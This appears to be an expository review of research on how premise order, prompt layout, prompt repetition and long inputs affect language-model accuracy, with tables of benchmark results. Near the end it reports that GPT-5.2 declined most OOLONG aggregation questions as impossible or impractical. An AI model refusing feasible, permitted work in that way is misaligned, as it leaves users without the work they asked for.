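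### Evidence for learned habits

GPT-4-turbo did better on completely reversed premises than on partly disordered ones, while PaLM 2-L did worst on complete reversal. Both models have the same kind of mask, so the mask alone does not determine which orders work better.

Later studies found similar disagreements. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tested models on chains of statements by several people and scored how well their answers agreed with the correct ones. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by 8.14 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16.48. In the example the paper examines, GPT-4o worked from top to bottom in both versions and happened to reach the right answer only in the shuffled one. Shuffling also made GPT-4o answer "yes" less often, which raised its score because "no" was more often correct.

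*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used inferences with only two premises, one general and one specific. In one type of inference, models typically did better with the specific premise first. When the prompt included worked examples, they often did better with the general premise first. Adding examples doesn't change the attention mask or the number of layers, so the best order depends on more than the architecture. Two premises are also too few to test the limits of a model's depth or capacity.

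*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced human-like fallacies in most of the models it tested. Premise order affects people's reasoning too. Models could have learned such patterns from human writing, but the similarity alone does not show that they did.

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, also blame learned patterns and tried to correct them with further training. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of logic problems, using either the original problems alone or the originals plus a copy of each with its premises shuffled. The table gives the average accuracy on the three sets after each kind of training.

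| Model | Trained on original order: original / shuffled test | Shuffled copies added: original / shuffled test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% / 61.8% | 70.7% / 69.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% / 52.9% | 63.1% / 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% / 44.5% | 58.7% / 58.4% |

The shuffled copies raised every score by 7 to 14 points. The advantage remained when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps, so longer training was not the only cause. But the copies helped almost equally on both tests, and the gap between the tests was already small. The result shows that varied orders make good training data for logic. It is much weaker evidence that a habit caused the drops in Chen and colleagues' test, where the gap was many times larger.

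A model can give consistent answers even when its hidden states depend on the order of the premises. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 16 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, with each list in 50 orders. The more accurate models also had hidden states that differed more clearly from one order to another. The rank correlation was 0.86 in the easiest setting. With three steps instead of two, it fell to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. A causal mask makes some difference between orders unavoidable. Tao's result suggests that this difference does not prevent accurate answers, but it does not show what causes the difference.

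### Newer models and reasoning models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Chen and colleagues' problems on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Tests on other problems suggest that the effect has shrunk but not disappeared.

Some of the apparent shrinkage comes from a difference in baselines between studies. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that GPT-4o lost 2.78% on shuffled input when the prompt contained no worked examples, and that the smaller GPT-4o mini lost almost nothing. He and colleagues' three models lost between 0.1 and 2.0 points before any fine-tuning, while GPT-4-turbo lost 12 to 20.5 points in Chen and colleagues' 12-rule test. Chen and colleagues measured losses relative to the order of the proof, whereas He and colleagues started from the original order of existing data sets, which need not follow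 a proof. Shuffling a list that is already in an unhelpful order should make little difference.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.4 on prompts that describe between 4 and 1,024 people standing in a line, with statements such as "James is in front of Andrew" in random order. The model had to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. It answered 77.1% of the questions correctly without reasoning, 97.7% with low reasoning effort and 99.9% with high effort.

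With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on shuffled statements, so putting them in the ideal order could add at most 0.1 percentage points. Without reasoning, the ideal order could add up to 23 points.

However, the task does not require a chain of inferences. The person at the front of the line is never behind anyone, so a single statement about either person in the question can be enough to answer it. The test mainly shows that a reasoning model can find what it needs in a long, randomly ordered list.

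Jiang and Zhai also compared two random orders of the same statements, and the accuracy of the GPT models changed by at most 1.4 points. This comparison gives little evidence about the difference between a proof order and a random one. Rewriting every statement in the opposite direction, for example "Andrew is behind James", lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 by a further 9.1 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by a further 11.2.

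With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original statements and 65.0% on a reworded and reshuffled version. Jiang and Zhai also changed their method of rewording at this size, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

Order still matters on harder problems. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave four open reasoning models lists of statements of the form "either a or b". The models had to decide whether all the statements in a list could be true together and, if so, find values that made them true. The researchers compared the order in which their program generated the statements, which usually keeps related ones together, with a random order.

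The order made a statistically significant difference in all four types of problem, though in one type the random order was better. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that neighboring statements in that type led the models to settle too early on a wrong structure. The evidence for an effect was weakest in the type most like Chen and colleagues' proofs, in which one statement implies the next until the chain contradicts itself. Such a difference would occur by chance 3.5% of the time in that type, and less than 0.3% of the time in the others. These probabilities don't measure the size of the effect, so they don't show whether it is as large as it was in 2024.

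Es-sebbani and colleagues also moved a single statement that linked two otherwise separate groups, to test whether models had trouble when it came late in the list. Its position had no significant effect. The models often restated the problem as an unordered set of constraints before trying to simplify it, so they were working from a copy of the premises that they had written after reading the whole list.

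## Tests that move, repeat or hide parts of a prompt

In Chen and colleagues' premise tests, the models wrote out a proof over many forward passes. The effect of order is easier to isolate when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, because the answer takes only one forward pass. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 decoder-only models on the same reading questions in two orders. Their average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54% when it came after them.

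### One passage in two places

Ok and Lee ran four existing tests on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and Google's Gemma 2 families. LogiQA contains logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, and SciQ contains science questions with a short supporting text. RACE-M and RACE-H are English reading exams from Chinese middle and high schools. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Each prompt ended with the words "Among A to D, the answer is:", and the model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability.

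The gap between the two orders was 6.2 points on LogiQA and 7.3 on SciQ, which have short passages (about 80 words in SciQ). It was 24.8 points on RACE-M, which has passages of about 250 words, and 20.8 on RACE-H, which has passages of about 350 words. Ok and Lee conclude that the gap is larger for longer passages.

Four tests are too few to establish this, because they differ in more than length. SciQ's questions cover general science, so a model can often answer them without the passage. In a separate test by Ok and Lee, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.7% on SciQ with no passage. LogiQA is so hard for these small models that they scored only 39% even with the passage first, so their scores had little room to fall. Padding the passages of a single test with irrelevant text would have isolated the effect of length.

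The gap also depended on which option was correct. It was 22.4 points when the answer was A, 20.5 for B, 19.2 for C and 9.9 for D. Ok and Lee attribute this to D's position right next to the passage. However, the causal mask prevents all four options from attending to the passage, so the mask alone can't explain the difference. A tendency to choose D when unsure would produce the same pattern.

### Habit, forgetting or the mask

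One of the three explanations Ok and Lee considered is that models are more used to seeing the passage first. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, uses many examples with the passage first, so it should widen the gap if habit is the cause. In nine pairs of models, the average gap was 14.70 points before instruction tuning and 14.12 after. Starting the prompt with up to five solved examples that had the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Ok and Lee concluded that habit is not the main cause.

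This test can't rule out habits from earlier training, which would affect both models in a pair equally. Both learned from the same text, in which passages probably come before their questions more often than after.

The averages also hide large shifts in individual models. Instruction tuning cut Gemma 2 9B's gap on RACE-M from 32.5 to 17.1 points, but raised Gemma 2 2B's gap on RACE-H from 14.9 to 22.0. Five of the 21 models gained 7 to 11 points from the solved examples, and three got worse. Training a model on thousands of questions with the passage last would test the habit explanation properly, but Ok and Lee did not train any models.

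Another possibility is that the model forgets the options while it processes a long passage. To test this, Ok and Lee asked the models, at the end of the prompt, to repeat each option word for word. The models repeated 94.7% of the options correctly when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first, so they had not forgotten the options.

The remaining explanation is the causal mask. When the question $Q$ and options $O$ come before the passage $C$, the states of the options are

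$$h_O=f(Q,O),$$

with no dependence on $C$. When the passage comes first, $h_O=f(C,Q,O)$, and each option's state can record whether the passage supports it. If this difference causes the gap, networks with bidirectional attention should not have one. The table shows the average accuracy on the four tests, in percent. Ok and Lee report the score without a passage for only some of the networks.

| Network | Passage first | Passage last | No passage | Gap in points |
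|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoder-only models | 69.3 | 54.5 | About the same as passage last | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 11.8 |
| FalconMamba 7B | 72.2 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 18.2 |
| Flan-T5, 4 sizes (encoder and decoder) | 68.0 | 65.7 | – | 2.3 |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 77.6 | 78.0 | 61.6 | −0.4 |
| BERT and relatives, 6 models (encoder only) | 21.7 | 21.7 | – | 0.0 |

FalconMamba is a state-space model, which reads from left to right without attention and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Its large gap suggests that the reading direction matters more than the attention formula.

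The encoder-only models provide no evidence either way. They scored between 21% and 24% in both orders, slightly below chance, and a model that can't do the task can't show a meaningful drop in accuracy when the order changes. Ok and Lee set aside a group of small state-space models for scoring near chance, and the same reasoning applies to the encoders.

Flan-T5 and Dream are better comparisons because both can do the task. Dream, which has bidirectional attention, scored about the same whether the passage came first or last. Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder-only model of the same size, scored 81.9% with the passage first and 65.5% with it last. But Dream and Flan-T5 also differ from the decoders in their training, so these comparisons don't show that the mask causes the whole gap. Researchers avoided this problem in the experiments described earlier by training one network with and without the mask,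 but on much simpler tasks.

Ok and Lee also removed the passage. On average, the 21 decoders did about as well without it as with the passage last. Gemini 3 Flash gained 9 points of accuracy from a late passage and 21 from an early one, so a stronger model can use part of a late passage despite the mask. Letting Gemini write out its reasoning reduced the gap between early and late passages to about 2 points.

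### Blocking one path and restoring it

To avoid comparing different networks, Ok and Lee also intervened inside the 21 decoders. They did this in three ways:

- In prompts with the passage first, they set the attention scores from option tokens to passage tokens to $-\infty$ and left all other attention unchanged. This imposes on the options the restriction they have when the passage comes last.
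- In prompts with the passage last, they replaced the options' states with the states the same model had computed for the same options with the passage first. They did this in the middle and late layers, for example layers 12 to 23 of a 24-layer model. This technique is called activation patching.
- They wrote the options a second time after a late passage. The new option tokens could then attend to the passage under the ordinary mask.

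| Prompt | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE-M | RACE-H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 39.1 | 94.2 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Passage first, options blocked from the passage | 30.5 | 60.9 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 32.9 | 86.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 54.5 |
| Passage last, option states patched | 35.2 | 87.6 | 62.2 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 35.6 | 91.8 | 63.6 | 59.7 | 62.8 |

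Blocking the path lowered average accuracy by 26.8 points, to well below the score with the passage last. Ok and Lee report drops of between 25 and 28 points for each of the three families, but the drops in their results for individual models average about 13 points for Llama, 11 for Gemma and 40 for Qwen.

For Llama and Gemma, blocking the path lowered accuracy by about as much as putting the passage last did (about 13 points for Llama and 14 for Gemma). Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 55.6% with the path blocked and 55.2% with the passage last. This is the study's best evidence that the options' access to the passage accounts for the gap between the two orders in those models.

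Qwen's drop is too large to have the same explanation. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5% on SciQ, although it scored about 93% with the passage last. The model could have answered most of these questions from general knowledge and had never run with a gap in the middle of its attention pattern, so blocking the path must have disrupted the network in some other way.

Patching recovered about 40% of the average gap. For Qwen2.5-7B it raised accuracy on RACE-M from 62.8% to 88.7%, close to the 90.6% reached with the passage first, but the six Llama models lost 1 point on average. The patched states may already contain the answer, because the model computed them after reading the passage. Patching therefore shows that the last position in Qwen and Gemma models can use an answer stored in the options' states, though it may also be able to get one from elsewhere.

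Repeating the options raised every model's score, by 4 to 14 points, but the average was still 6.5 points below the score with the passage first. The repeated options could attend to all the text they could have attended to in that order, so something else must account for the remaining gap, perhaps the question, which still came before the passage, or the unusual layout.

### Why the mask does not settle which order is better

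The causal mask blocks attention in one direction whether the passage comes first or last. If the passage comes last, the options' states can't depend on it, and if it comes first, its states can't depend on the question or the options. When the passage comes last, the states of a sentence in it could still encode which option that sentence supports, and the last position could then read the answer from those states. The last position can also attend to the passage and the options directly. Ok and Lee acknowledge that their formula limits the options' states and not the final answer, and that an ideal network could compensate.

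The mask alone therefore doesn't imply that a late passage is worse. The bandwidth arguments even imply that it should be better, because the network can use a question that comes first to select what to keep. But models usually do better with the question last, even when there are no answer options. Ok and Lee tested ten models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short texts, and scored the overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. The models averaged 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no passage. Adding a passage after the question therefore raised the average by about 32 points, far more than in the multiple-choice tests.

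The gap grew to 15.1 points when Ok and Lee put four similar but irrelevant passages after the correct one. This setup imitates a system that searches a document collection and adds the results to the prompt.

Older models behaved similarly. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) reports an average of 49.90% with the passage first and 36.44% with the question first. GPT-J, an early open model, improved from 33.3% to 64.5% on one set of questions when the passage came first, but did 1 point worse on another.

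Anthropic also advises users to put long documents above the question. Its earlier guide, *Long context prompting tips*, states that a question at the end can improve responses by up to 30% in tests. The current guide, *Prompting best practices*, still recommends this order for all of Anthropic's models. Neither guide describes the tests.

These results are consistent with the lower bounds. Most reading questions can be answered from one place in the passage, as in the INDEX problem, so knowing the question early saves little bandwidth. Knowing it early should help more with tasks like MATCH3, but none of these reading tests resembles MATCH3.

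The order effect most likely comes from both the mask and training. The mask determines which routes information can take in each order, and training determines which of those routes the model learns to use. A model that has mostly learned to compare options with a passage at the option tokens has no well-trained way to compare them when the passage comes later. Ok and Lee's interventions on the Llama and Gemma models support the claim about the mask. The claim about training remains untested, because testing it requires training on prompts in the less common order.

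### Repeating the whole prompt

A user who doesn't know the best order can avoid the choice by sending the prompt twice. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) repeats only the question and reports consistent gains in reasoning, except in some settings with ChatGPT. *Read Before You Think* (2025) explains the effect through what it calls backward dependencies, where a later part of a problem changes the meaning of an earlier part. Thomas's lost banknotes in the reordered grade-school problem are an example.

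Other researchers found smaller effects or none. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated the question three or five times for GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. When the prompt also contained a passage, accuracy mostly changed by 2 percentage points or less. Putting the question both before and after the passage also made little difference. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* tested re-reading along with other prompting techniques, and raised doubts about whether the benefits of several of them hold up.

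In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt, including any options or lists. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models: two versions each of Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and Claude 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model took ten tests and had to answer without reasoning. Six of the tests came from three multiple-choice sets, each used twice, once with the question before the options and once with it after them. Two were sets of mathematics problems, and the researchers designed the other two.

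Repetition was significantly better in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Under the lenient threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, and repetition would be worse in half of them.

The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as one would expect if repetition makes up for an unhelpful order. They were largest on the two tests that the researchers had designed for the purpose:

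- One prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33% with repetition.
- The other lists 40 names or numbers, drawn from only 10 different ones, and asks which one stands between two given neighbors.

As a control, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated version and told the models to ignore them. Accuracy did not improve, so length alone did not cause the gain from repetition. The control does not rule out that a second copy helps by giving a model more positions to compute in. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that blank tokens can provide such positions, but a model has to learn to use them, and none of the tested models had been trained to use rows of periods this way.

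The list task also doesn't show why repeating the prompt helps. In the second copy, every name comes after the question, so the model's internal state at each name can depend on the number 25. But a name's position in the list doesn't depend on the question, so the model could have counted the names on the first reading. Testing a prompt with the question before a single copy of the list would have shown how much of the gain comes from putting the question first.

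On the two list tasks, writing the prompt three times often worked substantially better than writing it twice. When models reasoned before answering, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 comparisons without a clear winner.

### Why a second copy resembles bidirectional attention

Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, explain the effect of a second copy by dividing the table of attention weights into blocks. For two copies of a text,

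$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{11} & 0\\ A_{21} & A_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $A_{11}$ contains the weights within the first copy, and $A_{22}$ those within the second. The causal mask makes both triangular. The zero block means that the first copy can't attend to the second. But the mask doesn't restrict $A_{21}$, since the whole first copy comes before the second. Every token in the second copy can therefore attend to every word of the text, including the words that follow it in the text.

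The shuffled prompt from earlier shows how repetition can help. It reads "A is true. If B then C. If A then B." In the first copy, the state at "If B then C" can't contain any information about whether B holds. At the same sentence in the second copy, the model can derive C by attending to the end of the first copy, where the state already contains B.

With $k$ copies, $(k-1)/(k+1)$ of the blocks that carry any information are fully open. This fraction is a third for two copies, half for three and two thirds for five, so the pattern approaches full bidirectional attention as the number of copies grows.

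Information within a copy of the prompt can move only to the right, so it can reach an earlier place in the text only by moving to a later copy. Two copies allow this once, whereas an encoder can move information to earlier places in every layer. Suppose a prompt reads "If C then D. If B then C. If A then B. A is true." If the state at each rule can apply only that rule, the second copy establishes B, the third C and the fourth D. Real models may need fewer copies, because a single position after the premises could do all three steps if the network has enough layers.

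The benefit of a second copy is also the reason that Tomlinson and colleagues had to tighten the definition of BAPO.

### Labeling each token

Most tests of repetition measure only the final answer, but Kukić and colleagues studied sequence labeling, which uses the state of every token. In this task, a model labels each word, for example to mark which words belong to a person's name. The correct label for "Washington" at the start of a sentence may depend on later words.

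They fine-tuned seven decoder-only models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four English data sets, which covered names, opinions about restaurants, details in banking and hotel requests, and words that signal events. They compared repetition with removing the mask, either from all layers or only from the middle third. The table shows some of the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false labels.

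| Model | Repeated text | Mask removed from middle layers | Mask removed from all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.2 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 79.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 |

RoBERTa, an encoder based on BERT, averaged 78.5 with only 0.35 billion parameters, but a Qwen3 model with 0.34 billion parameters did about as well when the text was repeated.

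The largest improvement came from the first repetition, which is direct evidence that a token's state is worse when it can't depend on later words. Repetition's advantage over removing the mask is less certain, because the table gives each model's best result among several numbers of repetitions, while each way of removing the mask was tried only once. The differences for Mistral and Gemma are smaller than the variation between training runs, but the 3-point advantage for Qwen3 1.7B is more convincing.

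Repetition can do better than real bidirectional attention because these models learned to work with a causal mask. Removing the mask forces the network into an attention pattern it has never used, as with the blocked path in Ok and Lee's Qwen models, while repetition keeps the familiar pattern. Kukić and colleagues also suggest that extra copies give the model more capacity to process each token. Performance usually leveled off after two to four repetitions, and the smaller models often got worse beyond that.

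Heavy repetition can also cause problems. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured how likely a model was to predict it in a new sentence. The probability usually rose with the first few copies and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22% after 3 copies and 6.5% after 30.

Wang reports a drop in all 13 models tested, but the measure compares the highest value with the value at 30 copies of a word, so it can never be negative. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 began to fall before 30 copies. Both encoders tested were among the 12, so the causal mask isn't the cause. But 30 copies of one word are very different from two copies of a prompt, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary repetition.

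### The cost of a longer prompt

A second copy of the prompt doubles the keys and values that the model stores and quadruples the comparisons between positions. Leviathan and colleagues found that response times usually stayed the same, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and writes no more output than before. The exception was Anthropic's models on very long requests. A prompt that fills more than half of a model's maximum input can't be repeated in full.

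Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, try to keep the benefit while repeating only some tokens. Their method has four steps:

1. The model begins to process the prompt as usual and pauses at an intermediate layer.
2. A small added network uses the states at that layer to estimate which tokens the model found hardest to predict from the text before them. Widjaja and colleagues trained it for this purpose beforehand.
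3. The program appends the 15% of tokens with the highest estimates to the prompt, after a line asking the model to pay attention to them.
4. The model processes the extended prompt and answers.

The reasoning is that predictable tokens add little information to the surrounding text. Repeating random tokens or the most predictable ones helped much less. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

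| Prompt | Tokens stored | Computation to process the prompt (trillions of operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 236 | 1.5 | 66.9% |
| One copy and a summary by the model | 277 | 3.7 | 67.9% |
| One copy and selected tokens | 280 | 2.5 | 68.3% |
| Two copies | 471 | 3.1 | 68.5% |
| Two copies, first one deleted from storage | 236 | 3.2 | 64.4% |

Using two copies of the prompt only doubled the measured computation because these prompts are short. At a few hundred tokens, most of the work happens separately at each position and grows in proportion to length. The fourfold increase in comparisons between positions accounts for most of the added computation only when prompts are long, so repetition is least practical for them.

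The gain of 1.6 points is far smaller than the gains on Leviathan and colleagues' list tasks. The models here could write up to 1,000 tokens before answering, which probably partly made up for reading the prompt only once. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a full copy lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 60.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 74.0% to 72.9% for Google's Gemma 4, and raised it by less than a point for Llama 3.2 3B. The selected tokens improved all three scores, though by only 0.2 points for Llama.

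The last row of the table shows the result of storing only the second copy, which Leviathan and colleagues had suggested as a way to avoid the overhead of repetition after the prompt has been processed. The second copy's states can depend on the whole text. But when Widjaja and colleagues tested this method, it did worse than not repeating the prompt at all. The model evidently still used the first copy while writing its answer, so the second copy's states supplemented the original ones without replacing them.

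Widjaja and colleagues also tried longer prompts from RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs. With 4,000 tokens, accuracy was 77.7% for one copy of the prompt, 79.2% for two copies, and 80.0% when they repeated only selected tokens (now up to 30%, along with their neighbors). With 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 72.3% for both one and two copies, and 0.9 points higher with selected tokens repeated.

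## Benchmarks whose answers depend on the whole of a long input

Most of the prompts in the repetition tests were short, but the newest models accept up to a million tokens and have become very good at finding a particular passage in prompts that long. In one of OpenAI's tests, a long conversation contains eight similar passages and the model has to return one of them, such as the second poem on a certain topic. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million.

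Models do worse when the answer depends on connecting many parts of the prompt. GraphWalks, another long-prompt test, describes a network and asks the model to start at one node, follow the links for a given number of steps and return the nodes it reaches. Scores run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missing and wrong nodes. The website Agentpedia gives the following results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report Anthropic published with the model.

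| Task | Prompt length in tokens | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search outward from a node | 256,000 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Search outward from a node | 1 million | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Find a node's parents, which link directly to it | 1 million | 83.3 | 97.5 |

In the parents task, every relevant link contains the node named in the question, so attention can pick out each link on its own. In the search, whether a link matters at the second step depends on the links found at the first, as in REACHABILITY. This probably explains much of the 18-point difference between Mythos 5's scores on the two tasks at a million tokens.

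Scores on the search have risen quickly. On LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a leaderboard for prompts of more than 128,000 tokens, Claude Mythos Preview leads with 80.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 61.5% and GPT-5.5 scores 45.4%. The older GPT-5.2 reached 94% on shorter prompts, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k*. Results for the latest models are harder to find, and the long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers only ProgramBench, a different test.

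### Finding one fact and combining many

In the simplest long-prompt test, called "needle in a haystack", a model must find a known sentence in a long document. Chroma, a database company, points out that near-perfect scores on this test have led people to assume that models handle all long inputs equally well. When Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, they became less reliable as the input grew.

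Unlike in a needle-in-a-haystack task, the amount of relevant text in an aggregation task grows with the document, so fetching a fixed number of tokens is not enough for long documents. The two hotel-review tasks by Schnabel and colleagues differ in this way, but their inputs had at most about 200 reviews.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues published *OOLONG*, a benchmark for aggregation over much longer inputs, in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They argue that most earlier benchmarks either test retrieval or rely on artificial inputs, such as lists of random words. OOLONG has a synthetic part, in which a program combines short texts, and a part that uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons.

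### How the questions work

The synthetic part draws on ten public collections of short labeled texts, such as news items labeled by topic or app reviews labeled positive or negative. Bertsch and colleagues used two collections for development and eight for the test. They chose labels that people can assign easily, and removed every text that two weaker models both mislabeled, which was at most 0.635% of a collection.

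A program then gives each text a date and a user number, and lists the texts without their labels until the prompt reaches the intended length. The prompts range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. For each length, there are 400 test questions of three types:

- Counting questions ask about the labels overall, such as which one is most common or how many texts have a given label.
- User questions ask the same things about certain users, or which user has the most texts with a given label.
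- Timeline questions ask how the labels change between dates or months.

The table shows five reviews from one collection, some shortened, with made-up dates and user numbers. The prompt would not include the last column.

| Date | User | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4, 2023 | 118 | "Great app! Works really well with Galaxy note 5" | Positive |
| March 9, 2023 | 205 | "Crash when set a demodulation! :(" | Negative |
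| April 2, 2023 | 118 | "doesn't work with rtl-2832" | Negative |
| May 6, 2023 | 118 | "Works great I am using HackRF One" | Positive |
| May 11, 2023 | 205 | "This thing is great." | Positive |

To answer how many of user 118's reviews are positive, the model has to pick out the first, third and fourth reviews, label them positive, negative and positive, and count two positives. A timeline question could ask in which month negative reviews first outnumbered positive ones, which requires a separate tally for each month. March has one of each, and April has one negative review and no positive ones, so the answer is April 2023.

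Each step is easy, but there are many. An app review takes 49 tokens on average, including its date and user number, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens can hold about 150 reviews and one of 128,000 tokens about 2,500.

An answer that is a label, date, user or comparison scores one point if it matches exactly and zero otherwise. For numbers, a model that answers $\hat y$ when the correct count is $y$ gets

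$$0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$$

points, so an answer that is off by two scores 0.56.

The transcripts come from *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a story and roll dice to decide whether their actions succeed. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long, and each prompt contains between 1 and 24 episodes. The questions include how many times a character rolled the dice and which spell came first in each episode. Bertsch and colleagues took the answers from records that fans had compiled by hand.

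These questions require more interpretation than the synthetic ones. In one scene, a player rolls the dice, realizes that the move won't work, takes it back and rolls again. The two rolls should count as one. The show is popular, so a model might have memorized statistics compiled by fans. To check, Bertsch and colleagues asked three models 100 questions without the transcripts, and the best run got 6 right.

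### Scores by length

The table shows some of the scores, which are averages over the questions at each length.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 tokens | 118,000 | 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.94 | 81.94 | 70.55 | 62.42 | 64.71 | 55.01 | 54.07 |
| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 76.12 | 61.24 | 46.36 | 58.74 | 45.72 | 36.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.29 | 64.32 | 53.47 | – | 54.97 | 35.72 | – |
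| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 55.67 | 50.04 | 48.02 | 50.58 | 32.98 | 26.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.80 | 47.32 | 35.31 | 23.10 | 45.67 | 32.15 | 25.38 |

The strongest models in the table are from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would do. Scores on GraphWalks have risen quickly, which suggests that both would score higher.

Part of the decline comes from the scoring. Suppose a model's counts are always off by 2%. If the right answer is 50, it is off by one and scores 0.75. If the right answer is 1,000, it is off by 20 and scores 0.003. The model's score on counts therefore falls sharply as prompts get longer and the counts get larger, even though its relative error stays the same. Questions about the most common label don't have this problem, because a small relative error usually doesn't change the answer.

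The scores also depend on how long models reason. Some ran out of output tokens before answering, which counts as a failure. This happened to Gemini 3 Pro on 45% of the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens.

Timeline questions were the hardest type in the synthetic part. The score gap between GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano was more than four times as large when the answer was a date as when it was a label.

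Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer questions using only the relevant parts of a transcript. They gave GPT-5 a search tool, the ability to run code, and up to five steps. It scored 16.15 points lower than GPT-5 with the full transcript on one-episode inputs, and 17.67 points lower on two-episode inputs. Five steps are few when an answer depends on dozens of details, so a system with more steps might do better.

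### Labeling the texts or combining them

A model could score low on a synthetic question because it mislabeled the texts or because it combined the labels badly. To separate these two causes, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every text and tested four models again. For most questions, the models then only had to pick out the relevant lines and count labels. Scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points.

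The gain from the labels did not consistently grow with prompt length, as it should have if small labeling errors had been accumulating. The labels also did not help GPT-5-nano more than GPT-5, so the difference between these two models doesn't come from labeling. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that combining information is the bottleneck. This fits Dai and Fan's result that the typical model can't reliably count more than about 50 identical items, since a long OOLONG prompt can contain thousands of lines.

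The corresponding test on the transcripts had a similar result. Bertsch and colleagues added a list of spell levels or a description of the types of dice roll, so the models did not need to know the game. On single episodes, this raised GPT-5's score by 3.51 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.57.

Some models also declined to answer, describing the task as impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the synthetic questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all the questions. The newer model therefore scored lower because it refused more often, at least at this length. It may have attempted the easier questions, so its accuracy on the rest could have been lower.

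GPT-5.2 did very well on OpenAI's test of retrieval among similar passages in a long conversation, so a high retrieval score doesn't guarantee that a model will even attempt an aggregation task.

### The question comes last

Each OOLONG prompt gives general instructions, including the possible labels, at both the beginning and the end, but gives the specific question only at the end. Bertsch and colleagues chose this order so that a provider can store the keys and values for a long prompt once and reuse them for 25 questions. Under the causal mask, this order also means that the state of each line can't depend on the question.

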